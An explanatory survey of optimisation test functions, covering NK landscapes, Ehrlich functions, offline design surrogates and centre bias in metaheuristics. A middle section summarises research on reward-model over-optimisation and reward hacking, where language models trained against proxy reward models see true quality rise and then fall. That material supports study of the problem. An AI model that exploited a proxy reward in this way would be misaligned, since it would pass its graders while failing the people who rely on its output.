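NK landscapes came out of theoretical biology in the late 1980s. A candidate solution is a string of N bits, and its neighbours are the strings that differ from it in one bit. Each bit makes a contribution to the string's value, which depends on the bit itself and on K others. *Local Optima Networks* (2014) gives the formula:

Φ(s) = (1/N) × [φ₁(s₁ and its K partners) + … + φ_N(s_N and its K partners)]

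A generator draws every possible contribution at random, usually between 0 and 1, and higher totals are better. Suppose N = 3 and K = 1, and let each bit's partner be the next one, with the first bit following the third. The generator then needs twelve numbers, for example these:

| Contribution | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit 1, with bit 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Bit 2, with bit 3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
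| Bit 3, with bit 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

In the string 110, the first bit and its partner read 11 and contribute 0.9. The second bit and its partner read 10 and contribute 0.1, and the third bit and its partner read 01 and contribute 0.3. The value is 1.3/3, or 0.43. The other strings work out as follows:

| String | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
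| Value | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.80 |

The global optimum is 111, but 000 is also better than all three of its neighbours. An optimiser that always makes the best single flip ends at 000 from half of the eight starting strings.

With K = 0, each bit has a better setting regardless of the others, so the landscape has a single peak. At the other extreme, K = N − 1, flipping one bit changes every contribution, so neighbouring strings have unrelated values. Any of a string and its N neighbours is then equally likely to be the best, so a string is a local optimum with probability 1/(N + 1). The expected number of local optima among all 2^N strings is therefore 2^N/(N + 1).

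For values of K in between, researchers can count the local optima. Ochoa, Tomassini and colleagues (2008), in *A Study of NK Landscapes' Basins and Local Optima Networks*, generated 30 landscapes for each setting and started a local search from every string. With N = 16, they found on average 33 local optima at K = 2, 890 at K = 8 and 3,868 at K = 15. For K = 15, the formula gives 3,855.

These averages describe individual landscapes less well at low K. The standard deviation was 15 at K = 2, nearly half the mean, but only 33 at K = 15, less than 1% of the mean. *Effect of group organization on the performance of cooperative processes* (2016) points out that N and K do not determine the number or location of the local optima. The landscape it used, with N = 16 and K = 5, happened to have 296. Studying the effect of ruggedness with NK landscapes therefore requires many randomly drawn landscapes,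 especially at low K.

The generator also does not output the best string. A computer can check all 65,536 strings of 16 bits, but not the roughly 10^30 strings of 100 bits. According to *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013), deciding whether the global optimum exceeds a given value is NP-complete for K of 2 or more, so no known method is fast on every case. When each bit depends only on a few adjacent bits, however, dynamic programming finds the optimum efficiently even in long strings. Where the optimum cannot be found, a tester can only compare optimisers with each other or with the best string anyone has found, as in a practical problem whose best value is unknown.

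### Ehrlich functions

In *Closed-Form Test Functions for Biophysical Sequence Optimization Algorithms*, Stanton, Alberstein and colleagues (2024) aimed to build a landscape that has a known best value and resembles antibody design. An antibody is a protein whose amino acid sequence affects how strongly it binds a target. Most random sequences do not fold into a working protein, so a laboratory learns nothing from them. In those that do fold, particular amino acids have to sit at particular distances from each other, and one change may help only after another has been made.

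The builder first sets up a Markov process, which generates a sequence by choosing each symbol with probabilities that depend on the symbol before it. Some transitions have probability zero, and any sequence that contains one is infeasible and scores minus infinity. Repeating a symbol is always allowed, and every symbol can eventually lead to every other.

Next, the builder runs the process to get one short feasible sequence and cuts it into c motifs of k symbols each. Every motif receives a random spacing, which says how far apart its symbols have to be. A motif can sit anywhere in the sequence, so the score counts its correct symbols at the best position. The function then rounds this count down to a multiple of k/q and divides by k. With q = k, every correct symbol counts. With q = 1, only a complete motif does. The score of a feasible sequence is the product of its motif scores:

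f(x) = h₁ × h₂ × … × h_c

Stanton and colleagues give an example with the symbols 0, 1, 2 and 3 and sequences of length 8. The banned transitions are 0 to 1, 1 to 3 and 3 to 0. The first motif is a 0 followed three places later by a 3, and the second is a 1 followed two places later by a 2.

The sequence 0 0 2 2 1 1 2 2 has no banned transition. With q = 2, the first motif scores 0.5, because the sequence has a 0 in a suitable place but no 3. The second motif is complete and scores 1, so the product is 0.5. Changing the fourth symbol to 3 completes the first motif and raises the score to 1, the best possible. Changing it to 1 leaves the score at 0.5, and changing it to 0 creates the banned transition from 0 to 1 and gives minus infinity. If q were 1, the original sequence would score 0, with no sign that one edit could solve the problem.

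Multiplying the motif scores makes the value of an improvement depend on the rest of the sequence. Completing a half-complete first motif adds 0.5 if the second motif is complete, but only 0.25 if the second is also half complete.

To guarantee a solution, the builder makes the sequence long enough to hold all the spaced motifs end to end and fills each gap by repeating the symbol before it. In the example this gives 0 0 0 3 1 1 2 2, where every transition is either a repeat or part of the original feasible sequence. The sequence above, 0 0 2 3 1 1 2 2, is another solution, so the builder knows the best value and one way to reach it but not every way.

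Random sampling is a poor way to search for these solutions. In the four-symbol example, about 26% of random sequences of length 8 are feasible. At length 128 the share falls to about one in 37 billion.

| | BBOB | NK | Ehrlich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best value | Known | Unknown in most large cases | Known, always 1 |
| A best solution | Known | Unknown in most large cases | At least one known |
| Number of local optima | Approximate, for some functions | Average known for some settings | Not fixed by the construction |
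| Controls on difficulty | Choice of function and dimension | N and K | Symbols, length, motifs and q |

### How optimisers did on Ehrlich functions

Stanton and colleagues ran a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines the best sequences in a population, using a population of a million. It solved easy functions quickly but had not solved harder ones after more than 500 million evaluations. More or longer motifs made the problem harder. Longer sequences also made it harder, but only up to a point, perhaps because very long ones have enough room to keep motifs from clashing.

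The rounding parameter q had the strongest effect. With motifs of eight symbols, performance dropped when q went from 8 to 4 and collapsed at q = 2. The function's known structure explains the collapse. At q = 2, an improvement may require four specific changes at once, but the algorithm changed only one or two symbols at a time on average. Stanton and colleagues then tried 512 settings of the algorithm on one function, using over 200 billion evaluations, more than any laboratory could run. The best setting mutated more aggressively and usually did better, but on some random seeds it barely helped, because more mutation also produces more infeasible sequences.

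In *Generalists vs. Specialists*, Chen, Stanton and colleagues (2024) compared the genetic algorithm with LaMBO-2, a specialised optimiser for protein design, and with their own method, LLOME, which repeatedly retrains a language model on scored sequences and uses it to generate better ones. All methods performed about equally on an easy function, which they solved at once, and on a difficult one, where they made almost no progress. They differed only on two functions of medium difficulty. The best version of LLOME won on the first (sequence length 32), and LaMBO-2 won on the second (length 128).

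This split is weak evidence for either method. Chen and colleagues tuned their settings on the first medium function and reused them on the others, so the function LLOME won on was the one used for tuning. LaMBO-2 has about 0.01% as many parameters as the language model, so it takes much less compute to run.

Two language models from January 2025 also received a full description of the first medium function, including its motifs and banned transitions. In eight attempts each, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking found a perfect solution and OpenAI's o1 reached a best score of 0.0625. Most answers were infeasible or scored close to zero. Both models are now old, so the result is weak evidence of what current ones can do.

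Knowing the objective also revealed a proxy failure inside LLOME. Between rounds, the method chooses which sequences to evaluate by the likelihood the language model assigns them. In two of its three versions, likelihood predicted the true score fairly well up to 0.7, but above that, more likely sequences scored worse. Researchers can detect such a reversal quickly here because computing the true score takes almost no time.

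A new random seed gives a new Ehrlich function, so a researcher can tune on some functions and test on others. Chen and colleagues add that the classic test functions and their solutions are almost certainly in language models' training data, whereas a new function has no published solution. Ehrlich functions are also easy to share, and *A survey and benchmark of high-dimensional Bayesian optimization of discrete sequences* (2024) presents them as an alternative to protein simulators that may raise licensing problems. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses a later version, in which an extra response function changes how partly complete motifs count.

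### What the builder has to assume

A test landscape can be known exactly and still be irrelevant to real problems. Stanton and colleagues argue that a test function need not correlate with any real objective, as long as it shares the "essential geometry" of the real problems. They compare their functions to the Ising model, a grid of interacting spins that is far simpler than a real magnet but still predicts phase transitions. Gradient descent supports the argument in a limited way, because under suitable conditions it provably works on every function in a certain mathematical class, whatever the function describes.

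They also argue against the alternatives. Complete databases of measured sequences cover only small search spaces. Statistical models fitted to laboratory data cover larger ones, but they are reliable only near the data, and optimisers easily find false optima elsewhere. Many simulations are slow, and some give high scores to trivial designs that nobody wants. With an Ehrlich function, the score matches the goal of the test because the goal is to maximise the function itself.

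Stanton and colleagues concede that nobody can write down the true conditions for a protein to be produced, so banned transitions are only a stylised substitute. They leave out measurement noise, competing objectives and changes in the environment because, they argue, these do not fundamentally change the search problem. That is doubtful for noise, which introduces the optimiser's curse. They also recommend using several types of test function together.

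Their experiments show that Ehrlich functions are hard and that the difficulty has an understandable cause. To show that the functions also have the right geometry, someone would have to find that optimisers that do well on them also do well in the laboratory. Physicists accepted the Ising model because of that kind of agreement with experiment.

BBOB rests on a similar assumption. Finck and colleagues write that they chose difficulties they "believe" occur in practice, and that they "hope" the suite reflects the harder problems people meet. Naser and colleagues observe that many older test functions became standard because they were mathematically convenient. BBOB's builders removed some of the regularities that convenient formulas produce, such as optima on a regular grid. But real problems also have regularities, which a good optimiser should exploit. Hansen and colleagues call it an open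 question which of these are common, so a builder cannot be sure that a transformation removes only artificial structure.

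## Measuring over-optimisation when the true objective is known

Users of a proxy seldom know how closely it matches their goal. An experimenter can measure the mismatch by choosing a known function as the true objective. The experimenter labels a limited number of examples with this function, fits a proxy to those labels, and then optimises the proxy while recording both scores. The optimiser uses only the proxy score. The experimenter can compute the true score at any point during optimisation, whereas measuring human satisfaction would require new judgements from people each time.

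### A gold model in place of people

Developers of language models often optimise against a reward model, a network trained on pairs of answers to predict which one a person would prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, is the founding study of how far developers can push such a proxy. In place of people, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They scored 100,000 pairs of answers with it and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They held back 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

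They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against these proxies in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. To measure the amount of optimisation, they used the KL divergence, which is zero when the optimised model gives answers with the same probabilities as the original and grows as the two move apart. For best-of-n it depends only on n (with natural logarithms):

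KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

As optimisation increased, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a gold score of 0 for the original model, these formulas fitted the gold curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at d = α/(2β). The gold score there is α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β), the position of the peak, as the maximum score.) For example, if α were 0.8 and β were 0.2 (invented values), the peak would be at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to about 147 answers.

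| Answers generated | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.67 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.53 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten answers, and choosing among 60,000 gives a lower gold score than choosing among ten. The peak's position is very sensitive to β. Halving β to 0.1 doubles the best gold score to 1.6 but moves the peak to about 24 million answers.

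For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, the peak is 0.74, at a KL divergence of about 55. In the experiments, too, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar gain, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation between methods.

Their best evidence for the best-of-n formula is that it correctly predicted later results. They chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they ran the experiment up to n = 60,000.

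Larger proxies and more data both improved the gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but going through the same ones four times did not. A larger, 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Penalising movement away from the original model raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence without raising the gold score, so it worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

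Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in the gold score to the extremal mechanism, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. They reason that independent normal errors would never make the gold score fall. Their explanation is plausible given the curves, but no experiment in the paper isolates the cause.

### What later work confirmed and revised

The rise and fall also appears when a language model is trained directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured how often GPT-4 preferred these models' answers, and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern when the proxy is a rubric, a list of criteria for grading answers.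 On medical questions unlike those used in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

The curve of true score against optimisation can take other shapes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy which overstates every answer by the same amount still ranks the answers correctly, so best-of-n can't lower the true score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a theorem under which the true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation increases, so it could rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

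The theorem requires only that the true reward be bounded, which does not seem to be enough to guarantee a single peak. Suppose one answer in 100 has a proxy score of 2, one in 100,000 has a score of 3, one in 100 million has a score of 4, and the rest have a score of 1. Suppose also that answers with even scores are good and those with odd scores are bad. Best-of-1,000 then nearly always returns a good answer, best-of-3-million a bad one, and best-of-10-billion a good one again. This pattern may be rare in practice, but it is worth checking in each case whether there is a single peak.

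Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how their curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They start from a simplified model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent normal values with standard deviation σ. If the data contain M comparisons, a fraction p of all answers suits any given prompt, and K is the largest KL divergence allowed, the average gain in true reward is at most

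σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The data term reflects how many suitable answers the comparisons cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The optimiser can do no better than find the best of those 2pM, because the data contain no information about any other answer. The best of 2pM normal values lies roughly σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the average. Raising the KL divergence much above log(pM) therefore brings no further gain, and Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

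They tested the data term with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. With the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, a curve based on log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. These results show that the benefit of more data shrinks quickly for this proxy, but they hardly distinguish between the two logarithmic forms. √(log M) had a clearer advantage with the larger proxies when the labels had no noise. When random noise changed about a third of the labels, the new law still explained about 95% or more of the variation.

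If the law holds, doubling the attainable gain through data alone requires quadrupling the logarithm of the number of useful comparisons, for example by going from about 1,000 to about a trillion. The bound levels off and never falls, so it limits the height of the peak but doesn't explain the decline after it. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human preferences or with a language model trained against the proxy.

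### Surrogates fitted to past designs

Engineers face the same problem in offline model-based optimisation, where they have records of past designs but cannot test new ones during the search. They usually train a neural network, called a surrogate, to predict a design's value, then repeatedly adjust a design in the direction that raises the prediction fastest. The search often moves into regions without data, where the surrogate's predictions are far too high. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) call this "objective hacking" in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*.

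An offline method that stays close to its data avoids designs where the surrogate is wrong, but this limits how much it can improve. Such methods can sometimes beat every past design. For example, if a design's value is the sum of the values of its separate parts, and the records contain the best version of each part but never all of them in one design, a method can do better by combining them. A good method has to move far enough from the data to find such combinations without reaching designs where the surrogate is wrong.

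*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) uses eight tasks to measure how well methods manage this. Each method receives a fixed set of designs with their values and proposes 128 new ones. An oracle, the function that serves as the truth, scores the proposals, and the method's result is the best of the 128 scores. In six tasks the oracle is exact, meaning that its values come from a simulation, a neural network's training run or a complete table of measurements. In the other two it is a random forest, a statistical model that averages many decision trees. The table gives rescaled scores, which can exceed 1, averaged over eight runs.

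| Task | Oracle | Best past design | Plain surrogate | Conservative surrogate | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot's body | Simulation | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.944 | CMA-ES, 1.214 |
| Hopper robot's controller | Simulation | 1.000 | 1.035 | 2.056 | Conservative surrogate |
| Neural network architecture | Training run | 0.436 | 0.433 | 0.459 | Bayesian optimisation, 1.079 |
| Superconductor | Random forest | 0.400 | 0.518 | 0.439 | Plain surrogate |
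| Drug molecule | Random forest | 0.605 | 0.307 | 0.633 | Lowest of five surrogates, 0.653 |

The ant task shows over-optimisation clearly. The search with a plain surrogate started from the 128 best past designs, one of which scored 0.565. After 200 steps of optimisation against the surrogate, the best of the 128 scored 0.293, so returning the starting designs unchanged would have been better. The scoring is lenient, because one good proposal out of 128 is enough. One defence of this scoring is that laboratories often test a batch and keep the best design.

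### Conservative surrogates

The conservative surrogate in the table comes from Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*. Their idea is to lower the surrogate's predictions in the places where an optimiser would exploit them. During training, the method repeatedly takes past designs and improves each one for 50 steps according to the current surrogate. It then adjusts the surrogate to minimise

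½ × (average squared error on past designs) + α × (average prediction at the end points − average prediction on past designs)

Here α sets the strength of the correction. The first term keeps the surrogate accurate where there are data, and the second lowers its predictions where the search ends up. To find a new design, the method starts from the best past design and again takes 50 steps, so that it stays in the region where training has made the surrogate's predictions conservative.

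If the surrogate is a table with a separate prediction for each design, the correction lowers a design's prediction by α × (r − 1), where r is the design's share of the end points divided by its share of the past data. With α = 0.5, the prediction falls by 1.5 for a design that makes up 10% of the data and 40% of the end points, and rises by 0.3 for one that makes up 50% of the data and 20% of the end points. A neural network spreads such corrections to similar designs, including ones absent from the data.

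On seven tasks, the conservative surrogate reached a normalised average of 0.985, against 0.852 for the next best method, which used the mean prediction of several surrogates. It was also the only method that beat the best past design on all seven. Its results were fairly stable as the number of search steps changed, and more stable than a plain surrogate's, which helps when the best stopping point is unknown. Trabucco and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions and with a large enough α, the surrogate does not overestimate the end points on average. They do not prove that the end points are good designs, and if α is too large the search never leaves the data.

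Caution can also limit improvement. In the architecture task, the conservative surrogate barely improved on the best past design, while Bayesian optimisation, which models the uncertainty of its predictions, scored more than twice as high. Fadhel, Tran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* that a surrogate's slopes matter more than its values, since adding a constant to a function does not move its optimum. They fitted a surrogate to a known function of four variables and found that its slope errors grew sharply as the data shrank. They therefore train the surrogate first on synthetic functions that resemble the target near the data. In *Diversity By Design*, Yao, Gee and Bastani (2025) leave the surrogate unchanged and constrain the search with a second network, trained to distinguish past designs from new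 proposals.

Several recent papers agree that average prediction error is the wrong target. Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, argue that a surrogate mainly has to rank nearly optimal designs above the rest. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) finds that accuracy along the optimiser's path is sufficient. For reward models, *Chasing the Tail* (2025) concludes that accuracy among the best answers determines the outcome.

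No training method can remove the problem entirely. Lyu and colleagues show that offline optimisation becomes unreliable when the best designs lie far from the data. This is because two objectives may agree on every past design and differ elsewhere, and a method that uses only past records cannot distinguish between them.

### When the truth is another model

The gold model is itself a proxy for human judgement, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Their appendix gives one series of answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 gave "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 gave a confused description of a tornado (−0.34), and best-of-30,000 gave an answer about potholes (0.55). The pothole answer is wrong but scored higher than the correct one, so it counts as an improvement in the experiment.

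A more general concern is that the gold model and the proxies may share mistakes. Gao and colleagues based both on GPT-3, so both may fail to detect the same faults. A proxy would then seem more reliable than it would if people judged the answers. Aouad and colleagues reduce this risk by taking their gold model and proxies from different model families, but they still use a neural network as the ground truth.

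Learned oracles have the same weakness. The random forest for superconductors ranked held-out materials well, with a rank correlation of 0.92, and was trained on more data than the optimisers received. But the held-out materials were real, while an optimiser may propose formulas unlike any real material. A random forest also predicts by averaging values from its training data, so its prediction for a new material can never exceed the highest of those values. The plain surrogate scored best on this task, but its score alone is not enough to tell whether it found better materials or formulas that the forest also overestimates.

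The case for these designs is largely practical. Gao and colleagues note that human preference labels are expensive and that measuring small effects at many points takes many of them. In *Design-Bench*, Trabucco and colleagues accept some loss of realism so that they can include fields where only physical experiments give the true value. The designs are also enough to show that optimising a learned proxy can lower the quantity it was trained to predict, because any fixed target will do for that purpose and a gold model's scores are the true values by definition. But claims about where the peak lies for human judges or real materials need evidence from those judges or materials.

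Exact functions such as Ehrlich functions avoid learned oracles, but Kim and colleagues warn that formula-based tasks are often smoother and simpler than real design problems. Questions with labelled answers are another option. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions with a proxy reward and measured its accuracy against the labels. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. In a larger comparison on 320 questions before and after training, 141 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. Because accuracy was measured against labels, errors in a gold model cannot explain the decline, although correctness on labelled questions is only part of what makes legal advice good.

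### Auditing a surrogate before trusting it

A laboratory that wants to use a surrogate must decide how many real experiments it can safely skip. In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) examine this decision on three tasks where they know the true value of every candidate. Two tasks involve choosing settings for a machine learning method, with 1,728 options in total, and the third involves 15,625 neural network architectures.

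R², the usual accuracy measure, gives little protection against over-optimisation. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. Suppose half of 1,000 candidates are worth 1 and half are worth 0. A surrogate predicts 999 of them perfectly but gives one worthless candidate a value of 1.1. Its R² is 0.995, but the candidate it selects is one of the worst.

Checking a random sample of predictions does not solve this, because selection favours overrated candidates, which such a sample may rarely contain. If a surrogate badly overrates 1% of candidates, the chance that the top-scoring candidate out of 100 is one of them can be as high as 63%. The actual chance depends on where the errors lie. Ma and Zhao trained two surrogates with the same method and found that both overrated about 25% of randomly chosen candidates. When each surrogate was used to select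 the best of 1,000, one never chose an overrated candidate and the other always did.

Ma and Zhao's audit imitates how the laboratory will use the surrogate. The auditor draws a pool of candidates, lets the surrogate select one, measures its true value, and repeats this many times. In one version, the auditor also measures a fresh random candidate in each round and records how often it beats the selected one by more than a set margin. Across 432 fitted surrogates, this rate had a rank correlation of 0.89 to 0.99 with the loss from trusting the surrogate, compared with 0.33 to 0.80 for R². Ma and Zhao acknowledge that an audit with so many measurements is close to a simulation of the outcome it predicts. With a more practical 120 rounds, the correlation was still 0.80 to 0.94.

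An audited surrogate can save many experiments. Random search needs about 100 true evaluations to find one architecture in the top 1%, while selecting the best of 100 with an audited surrogate needed about four. That is about 25 times fewer, or 14 times fewer for a project that wants 100 such architectures, once the training data and the audit are counted. A better search method than random search might close part of this gap without a surrogate. In a test on another task, a surrogate trained on poor designs and used without checks predicted a value of 0.43 for the design it selected, but the true value was 0.34.

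The guarantees require very different numbers of evaluations. An audit of about 120 evaluations can support a guarantee that selected designs will usually exceed a given value. Certifying that the surrogate will rarely miss a much better candidate in a pool of 100 took at least 5,990 evaluations in one of Ma and Zhao's examples. If the laboratory retrains the surrogate or changes the kind of candidates it considers, it has to repeat the audit. A surrogate saves no evaluations when the task is to certify the best item on a fixed list of unrelated candidates, because every item needs its own evidence.

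People could in principle apply the same audit to best-of-n sampling by judging the answers that the reward model selects. Reinforcement learning is harder to audit, because each update changes the answers the model produces and an early error can affect every later step. Ma and Zhao leave certifying such updates as an open problem.

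## Optimisers that exploit where the test function puts its optimum

A benchmark score can mislead even when the objective is an exact formula rather than a surrogate or reward model. Many classic test functions have their minimum at the origin, which is also the centre of the usual search box. An optimiser has centre bias if it tends to move candidates towards the centre regardless of the objective values there. On these functions, centre bias is easy to mistake for effective search.

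### Solving a function without looking at it

An optimiser can minimise the sphere function in 30 variables, f(x) = x₁² + … + x₃₀², by halving every coordinate at each step, without ever checking whether this helps. In a box from −100 to 100, if every coordinate starts at 80, the function's initial value is 30 × 80² = 192,000. Each step divides the value by four, so after 23 steps it is below 10⁻⁸.

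The same rule solves Rastrigin's function in 30 variables, despite its enormous number of local optima. If every coordinate starts at 5, the function's value falls below 10⁻⁸ after 22 steps. The local optima cannot trap this optimiser because it ignores the function's values.

If the sphere's minimum moves to −20 in every coordinate, a shift of one tenth of the box's width, halving still leads to the origin. The value there is now 30 × 20² = 12,000, and no earlier point on the path is better. The optimiser fails to find the minimum, even though the landscape has the same shape.

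### A test based on shifting

*The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use* (Kůdela, 2023) used such shifts to test 90 methods published between 1987 and 2022. Its 13 test functions have 30 variables each. The minimum is exactly at the centre of the box in eight of them, very close to the centre in four, and far away in one.

Each method ran 20 times on each function, with at most 50,000 evaluations per run. Kůdela averaged the errors of the 20 runs and counted any error below 10⁻⁸ as 10⁻⁸. He then shifted the function by 10% of its range in every coordinate, repeated the runs, and divided the new error by the old one. Without centre bias, this ratio should be close to 1. The final score is the geometric mean of the 13 ratios, and a score above 10 counts as centre bias. The geometric mean limits the effect of a single extreme ratio. For example, the Satin Bowerbird Optimizer scored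 only 3.95 despite a ratio of almost 50,000 on one function, because its other ratios were between 0.9 and 6.1.

The table gives the average errors of three methods before and after the shift. Differential evolution creates new candidates by adding the difference between two existing candidates to a third. LSHADE refines this method by adapting its own settings, and many of the best entries in recent competitions at the IEEE Congress on Evolutionary Computation (CEC) build on it. The Runge Kutta Optimizer dates from 2021.

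| Function | Differential evolution | LSHADE | Runge Kutta Optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 0.038 → 0.026 | 10⁻⁸ → 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ → 0.0000013 |
| Rastrigin | 398 → 398 | 10.8 → 11.0 | 10⁻⁸ → 29.9 |
| Ackley | 1.53 → 1.44 | 0.00000024 → 0.00000026 | 10⁻⁸ → 2.86 |
| Schwefel 2.26 | 14,300 → 15,000 | 164 → 180 | 4,190 → 4,900 |
| Score over all 13 functions | 0.97 | 1.03 | 73,600 |

Schwefel 2.26 serves as a control. Its minimum is at 420.9 in every coordinate, in a box from −500 to 500, so a pull towards the centre does not help with or without the shift. The Runge Kutta Optimizer's ratio on this function was 1.17. A general sensitivity to shifts would have affected this result too, so the optimiser's enormous ratios on other functions come from the central position of their optima.

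The shift also changes which method looks best. On the 13 original functions, the Runge Kutta Optimizer had a smaller error than LSHADE on six, a larger error on three and the same error on four. On the shifted functions, LSHADE had the smaller error on all 13.

The test flagged 47 of the 90 methods, including most of the recently proposed ones. The earliest flagged method dates from 2012. Kůdela quotes a criticism of other methods for "biased verification methods on easy problems" from the abstract that introduced the Runge Kutta Optimizer.

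This can happen without cheating, because a researcher who keeps whichever changes improve the score on centred functions will tend to keep a pull towards the centre, perhaps without noticing. In an interview with Brno University of Technology, his employer, Kůdela explained that good and bad algorithms are hard to tell apart on the older test functions because the result does not show how an algorithm reached it.

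### How much depends on the threshold and the shift

The overall finding does not depend much on the threshold. Based on the published scores, a threshold of 5 would have flagged 49 methods and one of 100 would have flagged 41. The classifications of methods near the threshold are less certain. Bird Swarm (10.9) and Jaya (11.9) count as biased and Moth Search (8.37) does not, but differences this small could easily be noise.

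The threshold can also miss a method that exploits only one function. If the other 12 ratios are 1, the 13th has to exceed 10¹³ to push the score above 10. Large scores are hard to interpret because they depend on the cut-off for small errors. The Runge Kutta Optimizer's ratio on Rastrigin is about 3 billion, but it would be about 300,000 if Kůdela had treated errors below 0.0001 as equal. A score of 73,600 is strong evidence of a bias, but it does not mean the method is 73,600 times worse on practical problems.

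The score also does not measure overall quality. The Runge Kutta Optimizer had a smaller error than differential evolution even on 11 of the 13 shifted functions. Centre bias may still have helped it, because a shift of 10% leaves most of the optima fairly close to the centre. But the result is a reason to doubt the paper's claim that improving the flagged methods is futile, since some of them may contain useful components besides the pull to the centre.

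The test is also weak because Kůdela used only one shift, which moves every coordinate by the same fraction of its range. All 13 functions have their minimum at a point where all coordinates are equal, and this remains true after the shift. An optimiser that tried only such points would have just one variable to search over, with or without the shift. It could pass the test with a score near 1 and then fail on almost any other problem. Drawing a different random shift for each coordinate would detect such an optimiser.

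The criterion also flags only methods whose errors grow after the shift. It does not flag the Memetic Algorithm, whose score of 0.0017 means that its errors were typically about 600 times smaller after the shift. This suggests that position matters for that method too, or that its results are unstable.

### Harris hawks and building design

Architects often tune a building's shape with an optimiser connected to simulation software, and can run perhaps a thousand evaluations. Ambrosini (2026), in *Hybrid metaheuristics for architectural design optimization under small evaluation and wall-clock budgets*, compared 11 solvers, allowing each 1,200 evaluations. One was Harris Hawks Optimization, a population method modelled on how hawks hunt, which had scored 162,000 in Kůdela's test.

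Harris Hawks came first, with an average rank of 1.6, on eight classic functions in 30 variables, most of which have their optimum at the centre of the search range. When Ambrosini randomly shifted and rotated seven of these functions, Harris Hawks came last on every one, and its median result on Rastrigin worsened from 10.5 to 339. A portfolio selector that switches between several optimisers during a run, and relied partly on Harris Hawks, also worsened, from an average rank of 2.5 to 9.9.

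Results on the transformed functions predicted Harris Hawks' performance on practical problems better than results on the centred functions did. Harris Hawks came last on all three objectives of a building-performance problem and tenth of 16 solvers on a concrete shell roof. Someone who chose a solver by its rank on the centred functions would have picked one of the worst for the building problem.

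The size of the reversal is uncertain for two reasons. Ambrosini was also testing his own solvers, one of which came first on the transformed functions. He also ran Harris Hawks with a modified schedule, which he later found harmful on 10 of 17 problems and helpful on none. He used the same schedule on both sets of functions, so it cannot easily explain the reversal, but it may have contributed to Harris Hawks' last place.

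Kůdela also applied shifts and rotations together, so his results do not separate their effects. Sroka and Wierzchoń (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis of the Transformation Using a Parameterized CEC 2017 Benchmark*, switched each on and off separately for 29 competition functions with 10 to 100 variables. They tested a hybrid of the Marine Predators Algorithm, whose original version scored 106 in Kůdela's test. Shifting generally made the results worse. Rotation alone caused no systematic decline, and adding a constant to the objective changed little. These results support the view that the position of the optimum matters most for such methods, but they come from a single algorithm, and many of the individual differences were too uncertain to show whether performance had improved or worsened.

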